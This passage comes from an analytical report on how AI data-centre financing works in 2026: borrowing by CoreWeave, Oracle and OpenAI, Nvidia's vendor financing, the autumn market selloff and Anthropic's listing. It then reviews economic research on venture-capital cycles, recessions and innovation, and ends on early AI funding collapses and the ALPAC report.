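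The rent is still a commitment, so counting only Meta's bonds underestimates what it has promised to pay. The outside investors risk being left with a very large building that few other companies could use if the tenant leaves before the debt is paid off. How much they could lose depends on the length of the lease and what the tenant owes if it leaves early.

### Loans secured on chips

CoreWeave can't borrow as cheaply as Meta. In late November its ordinary bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18%. (A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and receives every payment, so it rises when the price falls.) Meanwhile, banks were arranging a $4.5 billion loan for CoreWeave at 7% to 7.5%. The interest on that loan would be about $330 million a year, compared with $810 million at 18%.

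The loan is cheaper because lenders have a claim on particular chips, which Meta will use in a data centre in Georgia, and because Meta's rent will help repay it. The chips alone wouldn't be enough security, because they could lose about two thirds of their value in two years if new ones became plentiful. So the lenders are relying mainly on Meta. Globes reports that they expect the loan to be rated investment grade, even though CoreWeave's own credit rating is junk.

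These loans make CoreWeave's ordinary bonds riskier. If the company failed, the secured lenders would take the best chips and contracts, leaving less for bondholders. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November that the company would stop selling unsecured debt at current prices and borrow against customer contracts instead. Its growth therefore depends on finding customers that lenders trust to pay.

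### Borrowing against OpenAI's promise

Oracle has borrowed heavily to build the data centres that OpenAI has agreed to rent for about $300 billion. Its lenders have a claim on Oracle, which has a large software business, but Oracle's ability to repay them depends partly on OpenAI. If OpenAI paid evenly over five years, it would owe Oracle $60 billion a year, more than its run rate of about $50 billion at the end of November.

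OpenAI has no official credit rating, according to TechCentral.ie (2026), which makes it hard for the company to borrow cheaply. Oracle is in effect borrowing on its behalf. Oracle earns a profit if OpenAI grows as planned, but otherwise it has to repay the debt from its other business or find new tenants.

### Vendor financing

Suppliers can also help customers pay for their products, which is called vendor financing. Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, which spends heavily on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion of leases on a data-centre campus that will run those chips for OpenAI. If OpenAI can't pay the rent, Nvidia has to, so the campus's owner can borrow on terms closer to Nvidia's than to OpenAI's.

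The guarantee costs Nvidia nothing as long as OpenAI pays. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Nvidia would have to, probably at a time when it was selling fewer chips. Nvidia has a similar agreement with CoreWeave, in which it owns shares, to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell.

Vendor financing can be reasonable. Aircraft makers also help airlines buy planes, and Nvidia is better placed than a bank to find another use for its chips. But vendor financing makes demand harder to measure. When Nvidia gives OpenAI money that OpenAI spends on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's revenue rises even if no business or household has paid more for AI.

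### How one missed payment would spread

Suppose a cloud company has built one gigawatt of computing equipment for OpenAI at a cost of $38 billion and borrowed $30 billion of that. It repays the loan in equal instalments over five years at 7.25% interest:

$30 billion × 0.0725 ÷ (1 − 1.0725⁻⁵) ≈ $7.4 billion a year

Electricity adds $0.6 billion, so the cloud company needs $8 billion a year. OpenAI pays it $10 billion. (The loan and the rent are invented, but the cost of the site matches Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2.)

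If OpenAI misses a quarterly payment, the cloud company loses $2.5 billion of income but still owes its lenders about $1.8 billion for that quarter. It can pay them from reserves for a while and will probably give OpenAI more time, because a late payment is better than an empty data centre. If OpenAI still can't pay, the cloud company looks for another tenant. A new tenant paying $8 billion a year would leave the cloud company with no profit, but the lenders would get their money back.

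The trouble spreads if rents have fallen by more than a fifth. That is more likely if businesses are buying less AI from everyone than if OpenAI has only lost customers to Anthropic. The cloud company then can't make its loan payments, so the lenders take over the chips and rent them out for whatever they can get. That pushes down rents at other data centres, which makes the loans on those sites riskier. Banks charge more for new loans or refuse them, so other neoclouds order fewer chips. Nvidia loses sales just as it has to pay OpenAI's rent and buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity, so it has less money to invest in AI companies, and OpenAI's next funding round gets even harder.

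CoreWeave would be one of the most financially vulnerable companies. Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026) reports that it had liabilities of $87.4 billion and shareholders' equity of $4 billion at the end of September. A fall of about 4% in the value of its assets would wipe out that equity. Its debt came to about $47 billion, and lenders can claim against the whole company, not just one project, for $41.6 billion of it. Trouble at one data centre could therefore affect the others.

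CoreWeave isn't in immediate danger. It must repay nearly $11 billion in 2027, but its operations bring in only about $7.5 billion a year after interest, at the latest rate. It also has $5.7 billion of unused credit and contracts worth $132.5 billion. Its contracts with OpenAI total about $22 billion, at most a sixth of the value of all its contracts. The company expects its existing funding to cover its obligations for the next year.

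OpenAI is also not close to missing a payment. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* reports that the company claims to have more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would cover more than two years of operating losses at the latest rate, though some of it may not be cash, and OpenAI's payments for data centres are due to grow.

### The autumn of 2026

Investors began worrying about AI debt before most share prices fell. Weekly trading in credit default swaps on seven AI-linked companies, which insure lenders against a borrower's failure to pay, rose from about $2 billion in July to more than $9 billion in September. Interest rates also climbed in late summer. According to Investing News Network (2026), the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its rate in 2026 for the first time since 2023, and yields on long-term government bonds reached their highest since 2002.

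Higher interest rates alone add little to the cost of computing. A gigawatt of computing capacity costs $7.4 billion to $12.1 billion a year, and a one-percentage-point rise in rates adds about $0.19 billion, or roughly 2%. Higher rates matter more to companies like CoreWeave, whose interest bill of $846 million in the September quarter was four times its operating profit. Investors also have less reason to lend to risky companies when safe government bonds pay more.

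The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology shares, reached a record on 6 October. Two days later, AI shares dropped on a report that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion, much lower than investors had believed. CoreWeave's bonds fell the following week. Their yield rose from 9.675% when the company sold them in June to about 15% by 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). CoreWeave's shares lost more than 38% in the month to 23 October. On 29 October, after Alphabet reported negative free cash flow for the quarter, its shares fell about 12%, their worst day on record.

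On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, its biggest one-day drop since April 2025. The hundred largest companies in the index lost $2.5 trillion in value. Chipmakers fell much further than the hyperscalers, with Nvidia down 9% and AMD down 17%, while Amazon and Alphabet each fell 2.2%. Investors feared that Democratic governors would slow data centre construction. The Straits Times also reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects neoclouds were building for it.

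The Nasdaq fell another 5.28% on 20 November, wiping out its gains for the year. By then the seven largest technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion in about six weeks, according to The Standard (2026). Some of the selling had nothing to do with AI's finances. The whole market moved when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal, and again when he returned soon after.

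Share prices hit new lows on 25 November. The Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, was briefly 20% below its October record. An index of chipmakers was down more than 43% from its June peak, and Alphabet was about 35% below its midyear price. CNA (2026) also blamed proposed tariffs and rising inflation. Dell's shares fell even after it raised its forecasts for the third time that year.

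Shares recovered quickly at the end of the month. They fell again on 4 December, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue growth had stalled since September, largely because its newest model, GPT-6.2, had sold poorly. Nvidia dropped nearly 8%, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026), partly because of a separate report that it might delay a quarterly filing. South Korea's main index, which depends heavily on the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, lost 5.2%.

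### Which borrowers lenders distrust

Share prices show what investors expect companies to earn, but credit markets are better evidence of who can still borrow. The price of a credit default swap gives a rough estimate of how likely a company is to default. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, they would lose 60%, so a fair yearly premium is about 0.6 times the yearly chance of default. Over five years:

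Chance of default = 1 − e^(−5 × premium ÷ 0.6)

*KI-Schulden* (2026) gives the premiums for four companies. Alphabet's dates from 20 November and the others from 25 November.

| Company | Yearly premium | Estimated chance of default in five years |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 13.1% | 67% |
| SoftBank | 5.0% | 34% |
| Oracle | 3.6% | 26% |
| Alphabet | 0.9% | 8% |

These estimates are too high. Alphabet has so much cash that its chance of default is almost certainly far below 8%. Sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking the risk, and it trades so rarely that a few deals can move the price. On the betting site Polymarket, traders put the chance that CoreWeave goes bankrupt by 2029 at 28%. The ranking of companies by risk is more reliable than the numbers. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company and major OpenAI shareholder, comes second, followed by Oracle, which rents data center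 capacity to OpenAI.

Bond prices show a similar ranking. On 1 December CoreWeave's 2031 bonds yielded 16.2%, Oracle's 2035 bonds 8.7% and Amazon's 2031 bonds 5.5%. The US government was paying about 4.9% on debt of similar length to Amazon's, so lenders wanted only about 0.6 percentage points more from Amazon. Over three months the extra yield on Oracle's debt had risen by 1.78 points, compared with 0.15 points for four of its larger competitors.

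Even CoreWeave can still borrow when it has a good customer. By 3 December the loan tied to its Meta contract stood at $4.3 billion, investors had offered more than $10 billion for it, and CoreWeave was able to lower the interest rate. Lenders are refusing particular risks, especially those connected to OpenAI, but they haven't stopped financing data centres. They are also reacting to export controls. After the United States began requiring licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, banks paused a large loan for Nvidia chips at a data centre there.

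### OpenAI's smaller round

Companies can also raise money by selling new shares. Shareholders have no right to repayment, so a company can't default on its shares. In March OpenAI raised $122 billion this way. In September it tried to raise at least another $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but there wasn't enough interest from investors, so it cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

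Deutscher reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) that the first $11 billion arrived on 6 November. OpenAI was still trying to raise the rest in early December, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. Some analysts think it may have to accept an even lower valuation.

The full $20 billion would cover only about four and a half months of operating losses at the latest rate. OpenAI could probably raise more by accepting an even lower valuation. It would be selling 1.6% of the company for $20 billion, and at half the valuation it would have to sell 3.2%. That would be painful for existing shareholders but wouldn't leave the company without money. OpenAI would be in much more trouble if investors refused to buy at any reasonable price, which they haven't done so far.

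OpenAI has also postponed its stock-market listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "everything happening with safety" made it a bad time to go public and that the company felt no pressure to do so. TechCentral.ie, citing the Financial Times, says Anthropic's listing drew investors away. But OpenAI had already accepted the lower valuation by 6 November, almost two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, so the listing itself can't be the whole explanation.

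### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the day before one of the Nasdaq's worst falls of the year. News reports gave very different figures for how much it raised, mostly because they counted different things. NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) reported that the company sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, for $79.4 billion. Existing shareholders sold another $2 billion of their shares, bringing the offering to $81.3 billion, the largest ever.

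Seven technology companies also agreed to buy $26 billion of new shares at the same price. Anthropic expected to raise about $104.8 billion in total after fees, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026).

AFP's figure of $91 billion probably leaves out those seven companies but includes extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. If the banks bought all of them, the offering would total $93.5 billion, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. Subtracting the $2 billion for existing shareholders and about $0.6 billion in fees leaves about $91 billion.

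Part of this money is vendor financing. The seven companies are Google, Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, which all sell chips or cloud services, or help make the hardware. Google and AMD had already promised at least some of their combined $12.5 billion. But about three quarters of what Anthropic raised came from the public offering, so most of the buyers were not suppliers.

Anthropic's shares closed at $97 on their first day, fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and reached a record close of $126 on 4 December, when most other AI shares were falling. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) takes this as a sign that investors now distinguish between Anthropic and companies that depend on OpenAI. Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the September quarter, and OpenAI had about $10 billion. The record may also have another cause, because it came a day after the Nasdaq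 exchange announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December. Funds that copy the index will then have to buy Anthropic's shares, as Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) explained.

Investors put more than $100 billion into Anthropic's listing, even in one of the worst weeks of the year. But Anthropic has promised to buy about $895 billion of computing capacity, more than eight times what it raised. It will have to pay for most of that from revenue, and it has acknowledged that it may need to borrow.

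Even hyperscalers are selling shares. Alphabet planned a $30 billion share sale in June and a programme to sell another $40 billion gradually, according to the Miami Herald. In the last week of October, Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion. Lower share prices make this more expensive. After its 35% fall, Alphabet would have to sell about one and a half times as many shares to raise the same amount.

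### Warnings and replies

The European Central Bank warned in a recent report that it is hard to see who owes what in AI-related debt, and that "mutual commitments and interlinked ownerships" between suppliers and customers make this worse. For example, Nvidia shares, Oracle bonds and loans to CoreWeave all depend partly on OpenAI paying its bills, though an investor who holds all three might think of them as separate risks.

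The Business Times argues that even a levelling-off in AI spending could leave some companies struggling to pay their interest and rent. These companies have borrowed on the assumption that spending will keep accelerating, but their payments stay the same if it doesn't.

Ed Yardeni, a veteran market analyst, accepts that money, electricity and politics are all holding back construction, but calls this "healthy for the durability of the AI boom" (Ma, 2026, *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*). Scarcer money goes to better projects, which makes overbuilding less likely. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, says a slower buildout would also reduce inflation and ease pressure on long-term interest rates, making it cheaper to borrow for the remaining projects. It thinks a nationwide pause on data centres is unlikely.

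Optimists can also point to strong earnings. Cloud revenue is growing quickly, SK Hynix has beaten forecasts, and CoreWeave's quarterly revenue rose 168% in a year. Nicholas Mersch, an analyst at Purpose Investments, argued in March that this boom differs from the dot-com boom around 2000 because customers are using the capacity as companies build it.

Chipmakers' earnings are weak evidence, though, because they come from the spending that investors are worried about and would be high in a bubble too. Cloud revenue is better evidence because most of it comes from businesses with other sources of income. If capex levelled off while cloud revenue kept growing by more than $150 billion a year, as it is now, revenue would have time to catch up. Yardeni's argument is therefore fairly convincing for Amazon or Microsoft, but less so for CoreWeave, which has to keep refinancing its debts in the meantime.

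Growth in computing power could slow even if the boom continues and no one defaults. Ma cites a projection that the four hyperscalers and Oracle will invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030. If spending stays flat after 2027 and each dollar buys 1.7 times as much computing every year, new computing power will grow 1.7x a year, down from about 2.5x since 2024.

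### What companies could build with their own money

The companies that lenders distrust most account for a fairly small part of AI construction. CoreWeave expects to spend $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026. The four hyperscalers plan to spend about $730 billion, and the projection for those four plus Oracle is nearly $800 billion, which implies about $70 billion for Oracle. If CoreWeave and Oracle both stopped building, total spending by the six companies would fall by about an eighth. The drop would be larger if other neoclouds stopped too, but the hyperscalers could buy some of the chips that these companies no longer wanted.

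A complete halt in lending and share sales would do more damage. If each hyperscaler had been forced to limit its capex to the cash from its own operations in the September quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta would have cut about $46 billion between them. That would have left the four hyperscalers with about $163 billion of capex, an annual rate of $650 billion, which is 11% less than they plan for 2026 and at least 30% less than analysts expect for 2027. At that rate, if performance per dollar still improved 1.7x, they would add about 1.5 times as much computing power in 2027 as in 2026. Current forecasts imply 2.2 to 2.4 times as much.

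The hyperscalers could spend somewhat more than this by drawing on savings. But their operating cash would also shrink, because some of it comes from AI companies that depend on investors' money. If investors stopped funding OpenAI, for example, Microsoft would lose some of OpenAI's payments just when it could no longer borrow to replace them.

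## What do venture-capital cycles and recessions do to innovation?

Investors have pulled back from young technology companies several times since the 1970s, and economists have measured what happened to research when they did. Most of these studies cover startups funded by venture capital, which is money that specialised firms invest in young private companies. The startups were far smaller than OpenAI, but many, like OpenAI, depended on outside money to pay for research.

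### How a venture fund works

A venture capital firm raises a fund from pension funds, university endowments and other institutions, known as its limited partners. The fund usually lasts ten years. In the first three to five, the firm collects the money the limited partners promised and buys shares in startups. It profits when a startup lists on the stock market or is bought by a larger company, usually seven to ten years after the investment. The firm then passes the proceeds to the limited partners instead of reinvesting them, so it has to raise a new fund to keep investing.

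Venture funding rises and falls with the stock market, even though a ten-year fund should be able to ignore such swings. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021) reviews the reasons. Startups tend to list when share prices are high, so limited partners receive their largest payments near the top of the market, and high returns encourage them to commit more to new funds. Venture funds paid out less than $4 billion in the third quarter of 1999 and more than $20 billion in the first quarter of 2000, around the time the Nasdaq peaked. Those profits came mostly from investments made years earlier, so they were poor evidence of what new funds would earn.

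A market crash can leave limited partners, the investors in venture funds, with a larger share of their portfolio in venture capital than they want. Suppose a pension fund has $100 billion and keeps 15% of it in venture capital. Its other investments fall by 30%, from $85 billion to $59.5 billion, while the reported value of its startups stays at $15 billion because nobody is trading their shares. Venture capital now makes up about 20% of the total. To get back to 15%, the pension fund commits less to new venture funds, even if the startups are doing as well as before.

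New commitments to US venture funds rose from $7.6 billion in 1994 to $101 billion in 2000, according to the magazine Financial History (2023), and the number of venture firms rose from 136 to 632. After the crash, the funds didn't raise that much in a single year again until 2021.

Some of the extra money in a boom only makes startups more expensive. Janeway and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the money committed to venture funds raises startups' valuations by 7% to 20%.

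A wave of failures doesn't prove that investors were foolish, though. Research on 46 new products, from cars to penicillin, found similar waves in industries that grew up before venture capital firms existed. Many companies entered while nobody knew which version of the product customers wanted, and most left once one design had won. Many AI startups could fail in the same way while AI kept improving.

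### How much innovation venture capital pays for

Industries with more venture capital produce more patents, but that doesn't show that the money causes the patents, because a promising new technology would attract both investors and inventors. Kortum and Lerner (2000), in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, tried to isolate the effect of the money with data on twenty US industries over three decades. They used a change in 1979, when the US government clarified that pension funds could put some of their money into risky investments such as venture capital. Venture funds suddenly had more to invest for a reason unrelated to any new technology.

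From 1983 to 1992, venture capital was equal to less than 3% of what companies spent on research and development (R&D), but Kortum and Lerner estimate that it may have accounted for 8% of industrial innovations. If it produced 8% and ordinary R&D produced the other 92%, a dollar of venture capital was worth:

(0.08 ÷ 0.92) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 2.9 dollars of ordinary R&D

That agrees with the ratio of about three that SSTI, an innovation-policy nonprofit, quoted from the paper. The estimate is uncertain. *Does Venture Capital Spur Innovation?*, an earlier version of the paper, put venture capital's share of innovations at 15%, which would make the ratio nearly six.

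Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, since many protect trivial ideas and much AI research is never patented. Economists partly correct for this by counting how often later patents cite each one. *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examined 2.68 million US patents issued between 1976 and 2017. Venture-backed startups held 3.6% of them, but their patents were 2.9 times as likely as the average patent to be among the 1% most cited. The startups' patents also drew on a wider range of fields and cited more academic science.

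### Booms pay for riskier projects

*Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) tested the common belief that investors fund bad companies in a boom because money is easy to get. The study followed 12,285 American startups, first funded between 1985 and 2004, until the end of 2010. It compared startups first funded in busy quarters, when investors were funding many others, with those first funded in quiet quarters.

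Startups funded in busy quarters failed more often. The chance of bankruptcy was about 20% for a startup funded in a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) and 35% for one funded in a fairly busy quarter (the 75th percentile). But among startups that went public, those from the busier quarter were worth $54 million more on the day they listed, a large difference given that the typical startup that listed was worth $151 million. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

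More failures together with bigger successes suggest that investors were taking larger risks. If they had simply chosen worse companies, the successes should have been smaller too. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in a boom investors fund everything they would have funded anyway, "plus new, more radical things". For example, the venture firm Sequoia invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999, near the top of the internet boom, when Yahoo and AltaVista already dominated web search. By 2005 that stake was worth $4 billion.

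More radical ideas might also be available during a boom. To check this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much money buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies, often in old industries, so their fund-raising should have little to do with new inventions. But pension funds tend to treat buyouts and venture capital as one category, so a good year for one brings money to the other. When the economists used only the part of venture investment that this fund-raising predicted, the effects on failure and success were larger. That supports the idea that plentiful money itself makes investors bolder, as long as nothing else, such as general optimism, drives both kinds of fund.

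The same investors changed what they funded over the cycle, so the extra failures didn't come only from newcomers. But the larger successes came mainly from experienced investors, while less experienced ones had the extra failures without much bigger successes.

### Why investors avoid radical ideas when money is scarce

Most startups raise money in stages, and the first investor often relies on someone else to pay for the next stage. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that this makes innovative companies especially vulnerable to what they call financing risk, the chance that later funding won't be available.

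Suppose a startup needs $10 million to test an idea that has a one-in-five chance of working. If it works, the startup needs another $100 million and will then be worth $200 million. The investors' expected profit is:

0.2 × ($200 million − $100 million) − $10 million = $10 million

If they think there is only an even chance of finding the second $100 million, their expected profit falls to zero:

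0.5 × 0.2 × ($200 million − $100 million) − $10 million = 0

The idea is no longer worth testing, even though it is as good as before. Investors could provide all $110 million at the start, but then they could not stop after a failed test. If the startup spent all the money whatever the test showed, investors would lose $70 million on average. A conventional company that needs $10 million once and will be worth $12 million becomes the better investment.

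### What recessions do to startups

Howell and colleagues found that the number of early-stage venture deals fell by about 30% in US recessions, and the money invested in them by 39%. The number of late-stage deals barely changed. When COVID-19 reached the United States, early-stage deals fell by 34% within four months, but the slump was short, and 2021 was a record year.

The inventions that venture-backed companies still patented in recessions were also less important. Outside recessions, a patent from one of these companies was about 2.5 times as likely as other patents in the same field to be among the 1% most cited. In recessions, it was about twice as likely. Early-stage companies accounted for the whole decline.

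Howell and colleagues then asked whether startups had become less inventive or investors had picked less inventive startups. Companies that patented in both booms and recessions produced equally good patents in each, which suggests that investors' choices were responsible. Startups that had raised money in the six months before a recession also showed no decline, presumably because they had enough cash to wait it out. Investors also made a larger share of their deals with companies they had already invested in. Biotechnology lost about as much of its funding as consumer products did, so a fall in customer spending can't be the main explanation.

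*Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation*, a later version of the paper, finds that early-stage companies in startup hubs drive the swings in highly innovative patents. Most frontier AI startups are in such hubs, especially San Francisco.

These losses are modest for the economy as a whole. In normal times, venture-backed startups produce 3.6% of all patents, and their patents are about 2.5 times as likely as the average patent to be among the most cited, so they account for roughly 9% of the most-cited patents. In a recession, their share of all patents slips to 3.4% and the multiple falls to about 2, which lowers their share of the most-cited patents to about 7%. The startups lose about a quarter of their share, but this loss is only about 2% of all the most-cited patents.

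The finding that late-stage companies are safe is also limited, because it is clear only for the number of deals. The dollars invested at that stage fell a lot, but the decline was too erratic to be statistically significant. For a company that needs tens of billions of dollars, the amount invested matters much more than the number of deals.

A downturn in one technology can also reduce funding for another when they share investors. Townsend (2015), in *Propagation of Financial Shocks*, studied companies outside information technology, such as biotechnology firms, when the internet bubble burst. Those whose investors also owned internet companies became much less likely to raise their next round than those whose investors didn't, because the crash left their investors with less money.

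### Who cuts research, and who doesn't

In theory, a recession is a good time to do research. A company loses fewer sales by moving engineers from current products to future ones, and the new product may be ready when demand recovers. In *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment*, Berman, Aghion and colleagues (2012) followed 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004 and identified those short of credit by whether they had failed to pay their suppliers. Consistent with the theory, firms without credit problems shifted investment towards R&D in bad times. Firms with credit problems cut R&D sharply and didn't raise it by as much when sales recovered, so each recession would leave them further behind.

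The cuts appeared only in industries that rely heavily on outside money or have few physical assets to offer as collateral. Banks are reluctant to lend against research because they can't repossess ideas or scientists.

Young companies pay for research largely from sales and new shares. Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing innovation and growth*, studied American high-tech companies and found that both sources strongly affected R&D at young companies but not at mature ones. Mature companies can draw on cash reserves to keep their laboratories going through a bad year. The effects at young companies were large enough for changes in the supply of this funding to explain most of the research boom of the 1990s. Some of that research probably ended when investors stopped buying shares after 2000.

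Brown, Martinsson and Petersen later compared 32 countries and found that better access to stock markets raised R&D, especially at small companies, but not investment in buildings and machines. Better access to credit modestly raised that investment, but not R&D. This suggests that a crash in share prices would do more harm to AI research, while a shortage of credit would do more harm to data centres. A crash could still hurt data centres, because a young lab that can't sell shares also can't pay its data-centre rent.

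During the Great Depression, a years-long shortage of finance shifted innovation from independent inventors to large companies. Tania Babina, Shai Bernstein and Filippo Mezzanotti compared American regions that the crisis hit to different degrees. In the worst-hit regions, patents by independent inventors fell sharply and stayed low, mainly because inventors had lost access to local finance. The quality of their remaining patents rose, since weaker ideas disappeared first. Large companies patented more, and many young inventors went to work for them.

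These studies agree that young companies that depend on selling shares cut research when investors leave, while companies with their own cash cut much less. They disagree about which projects go first, since the Depression removed weak inventions while modern recessions seem to remove unusually good ones. One possible reason is that venture investors avoid projects that will need more money later, whereas independent inventors may still be able to afford to pursue their best ideas.

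### The downturn of 2022 and 2023

The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from almost zero in March 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023. Technology shares fell, few startups could go public, and venture funds returned little money to their investors. Worldwide venture investment fell from more than $600 billion in 2021 to about $462 billion in 2022 and $285 billion in 2023, according to the startup database Crunchbase. Late-stage investment fell at least as steeply as early-stage investment, which is another reason to doubt that large private companies are safe from funding downturns.

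AI companies as a group avoided the fall in startup funding. Crunchbase estimated their funding at about $46 billion in 2022 and $50 billion in 2023. Subtracting those amounts from total startup funding leaves about $416 billion for all other startups in 2022 and $235 billion in 2023, a 44% drop.

Stanford University's AI Index found that private investment in AI fell slightly in 2023, unlike some counts based on other data, which show it rising. But investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, grew to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. So the growth was concentrated in a small part of the field, while companies selling older kinds of AI had trouble raising money, as companies outside AI did.

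Most of the largest investments came from technology companies instead of venture funds. Microsoft reportedly agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion that September, and Google promised it up to $2 billion in October. These companies could invest from their own profits without first raising money from limited partners. They also gained customers for their cloud services.

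Some companies with plenty of cash became more selective about research. Meta cut more than 20,000 jobs in late 2022 and 2023, including those of a team that had built a leading AI model for predicting the shapes of proteins. Several members of that team started a company, EvolutionaryScale, which raised $142 million in 2024. The research resumed after a delay because investors wanted to fund AI again.

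AI may still be vulnerable to a shortage of money, even though it got through the downturn of 2022 and 2023. Rising interest rates caused that downturn, and ChatGPT arrived in the middle of it and persuaded investors that AI would soon be very profitable. A downturn that began with disappointment in AI would be more like the crash of 2000, which hit internet companies hardest because investors had stopped expecting the internet to be profitable soon.

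### AI's share of venture capital

According to Crunchbase, AI's share of worldwide venture investment rose from about a sixth in 2023 to about a third in 2024 and half in 2025. In 2025 five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Scale AI and Project Prometheus) raised $84 billion, or about 20% of the total for all startups.

Venture funding was even more concentrated in the first quarter of 2026. Startups raised about $300 billion, and AI companies received about 80% of it. OpenAI's $122 billion round made up two fifths of the total. Anthropic raised $30 billion, xAI $20 billion and the driverless-taxi company Waymo $16 billion, bringing the four companies' share to $188 billion. Thousands of others shared the remaining $112 billion, which was close to the total for an average quarter in 2025.

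Some of this money is venture capital only in a loose sense. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised about $110 billion of OpenAI's round, and none of them is a ten-year fund with limited partners. A fall in "venture investment" in 2027 could mean only that one or two of these companies didn't invest again, or that Anthropic was selling shares on the stock market instead.

The concentration may already be reducing the variety of research. Janeway and colleagues describe a study of very large private funding rounds since 2014, which found that the number of startups getting early-stage money fell most in the industries where late-stage money grew fastest. If a few investors will give enormous sums to the leading companies, early investors do better by jointly backing a likely leader than by funding many different approaches. AI might therefore lose some variety during the boom and more when money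 becomes scarce.

### Do the findings apply to frontier labs?

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories most resemble the mature companies in the study by Brown, Fazzari and Petersen. Advertising pays for their research, and companies like these cut R&D little or not at all in past downturns. But capital spending now takes all the cash from their operations, so they have less protection from a downturn than they used to and may have to choose between experiments and new data centres.

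Anthropic is more like the young listed companies whose research rose and fell with the stock market. But its November listing also makes it like the startups that raised money just before a recession and whose patents did not decline in quality. How long the money from the listing protects Anthropic depends on its revenue.

OpenAI is the most exposed of the three. It is a large late-stage company that relies on outside shareholders, the group for which Howell and colleagues' results are least certain. Its existing shareholders have good reason to keep it going, just as venture firms put more of their money into companies they already own during recessions. But SoftBank, one of those shareholders, is under financial strain, and if it had to save cash, its other companies could suffer as the biotechnology firms did in 2000.

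Government funding follows different cycles from venture capital. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it doesn't need a startup to go public before it can invest again. Such funds could buy when others are selling, although a worldwide recession would also lower the price of oil, which supplies much of their money. China's government can direct banks and state funds to support its chipmakers and AI companies when private investors won't. State support can also end abruptly, as it did when governments cut funding for AI research in earlier decades.

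The venture studies apply best to new laboratories trying something unusual. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, raised about $3 billion in its first year while saying it would sell no product until it had built superintelligence. Investors can't expect revenue from such a company for years, and it will need more money if its early experiments work. Financing risk makes such projects unattractive, and few investors would fund another one in a slump.

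How much a venture-capital slump would delay AGI depends on where the necessary ideas come from. If young laboratories did a tenth of the research that matters, and a slump cut their work by 39% (the average fall in early-stage investment during a recession), the total amount of that research would fall by about 4%. The loss would be worse if those laboratories were working on ideas that nobody else was trying.

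Large organisations seem to have supplied many of the important ideas so far. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model in 2024. An ordinary venture slump that did not cut the big laboratories' budgets would therefore probably delay AGI by months at most. A loss of confidence in AI itself is the greater danger because it would reduce funding for OpenAI and Anthropic as well as for startups. The two laboratories would then have to cut experiments, even if their best ideas were still untested.

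## What did earlier collapses in AI funding do to research?

Histories of AI usually describe two "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell sharply. The first supposedly lasted from about 1974 to 1980, and the second, which was longer, began in the late 1980s. Most of the money came from a handful of government agencies, so a few officials could end a line of research.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

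In the 1950s and early 1960s, American agencies paid researchers to build programs that would translate Russian scientific papers into English. In 1964 the sponsors (the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA) set up a committee, ALPAC, to review the work. John Pierce of Bell Labs chaired it.

ALPAC found no shortage of human translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The Air Force's machine translation program took 109 days to deliver a document, mainly because people had to correct the output and prepare it for publication, while outside contractors could take as little as 65. Uncorrected output was cheaper, but the committee assumed it took twice as long to read. If a document had more than 20 readers, the time they lost cost more than a human translation.

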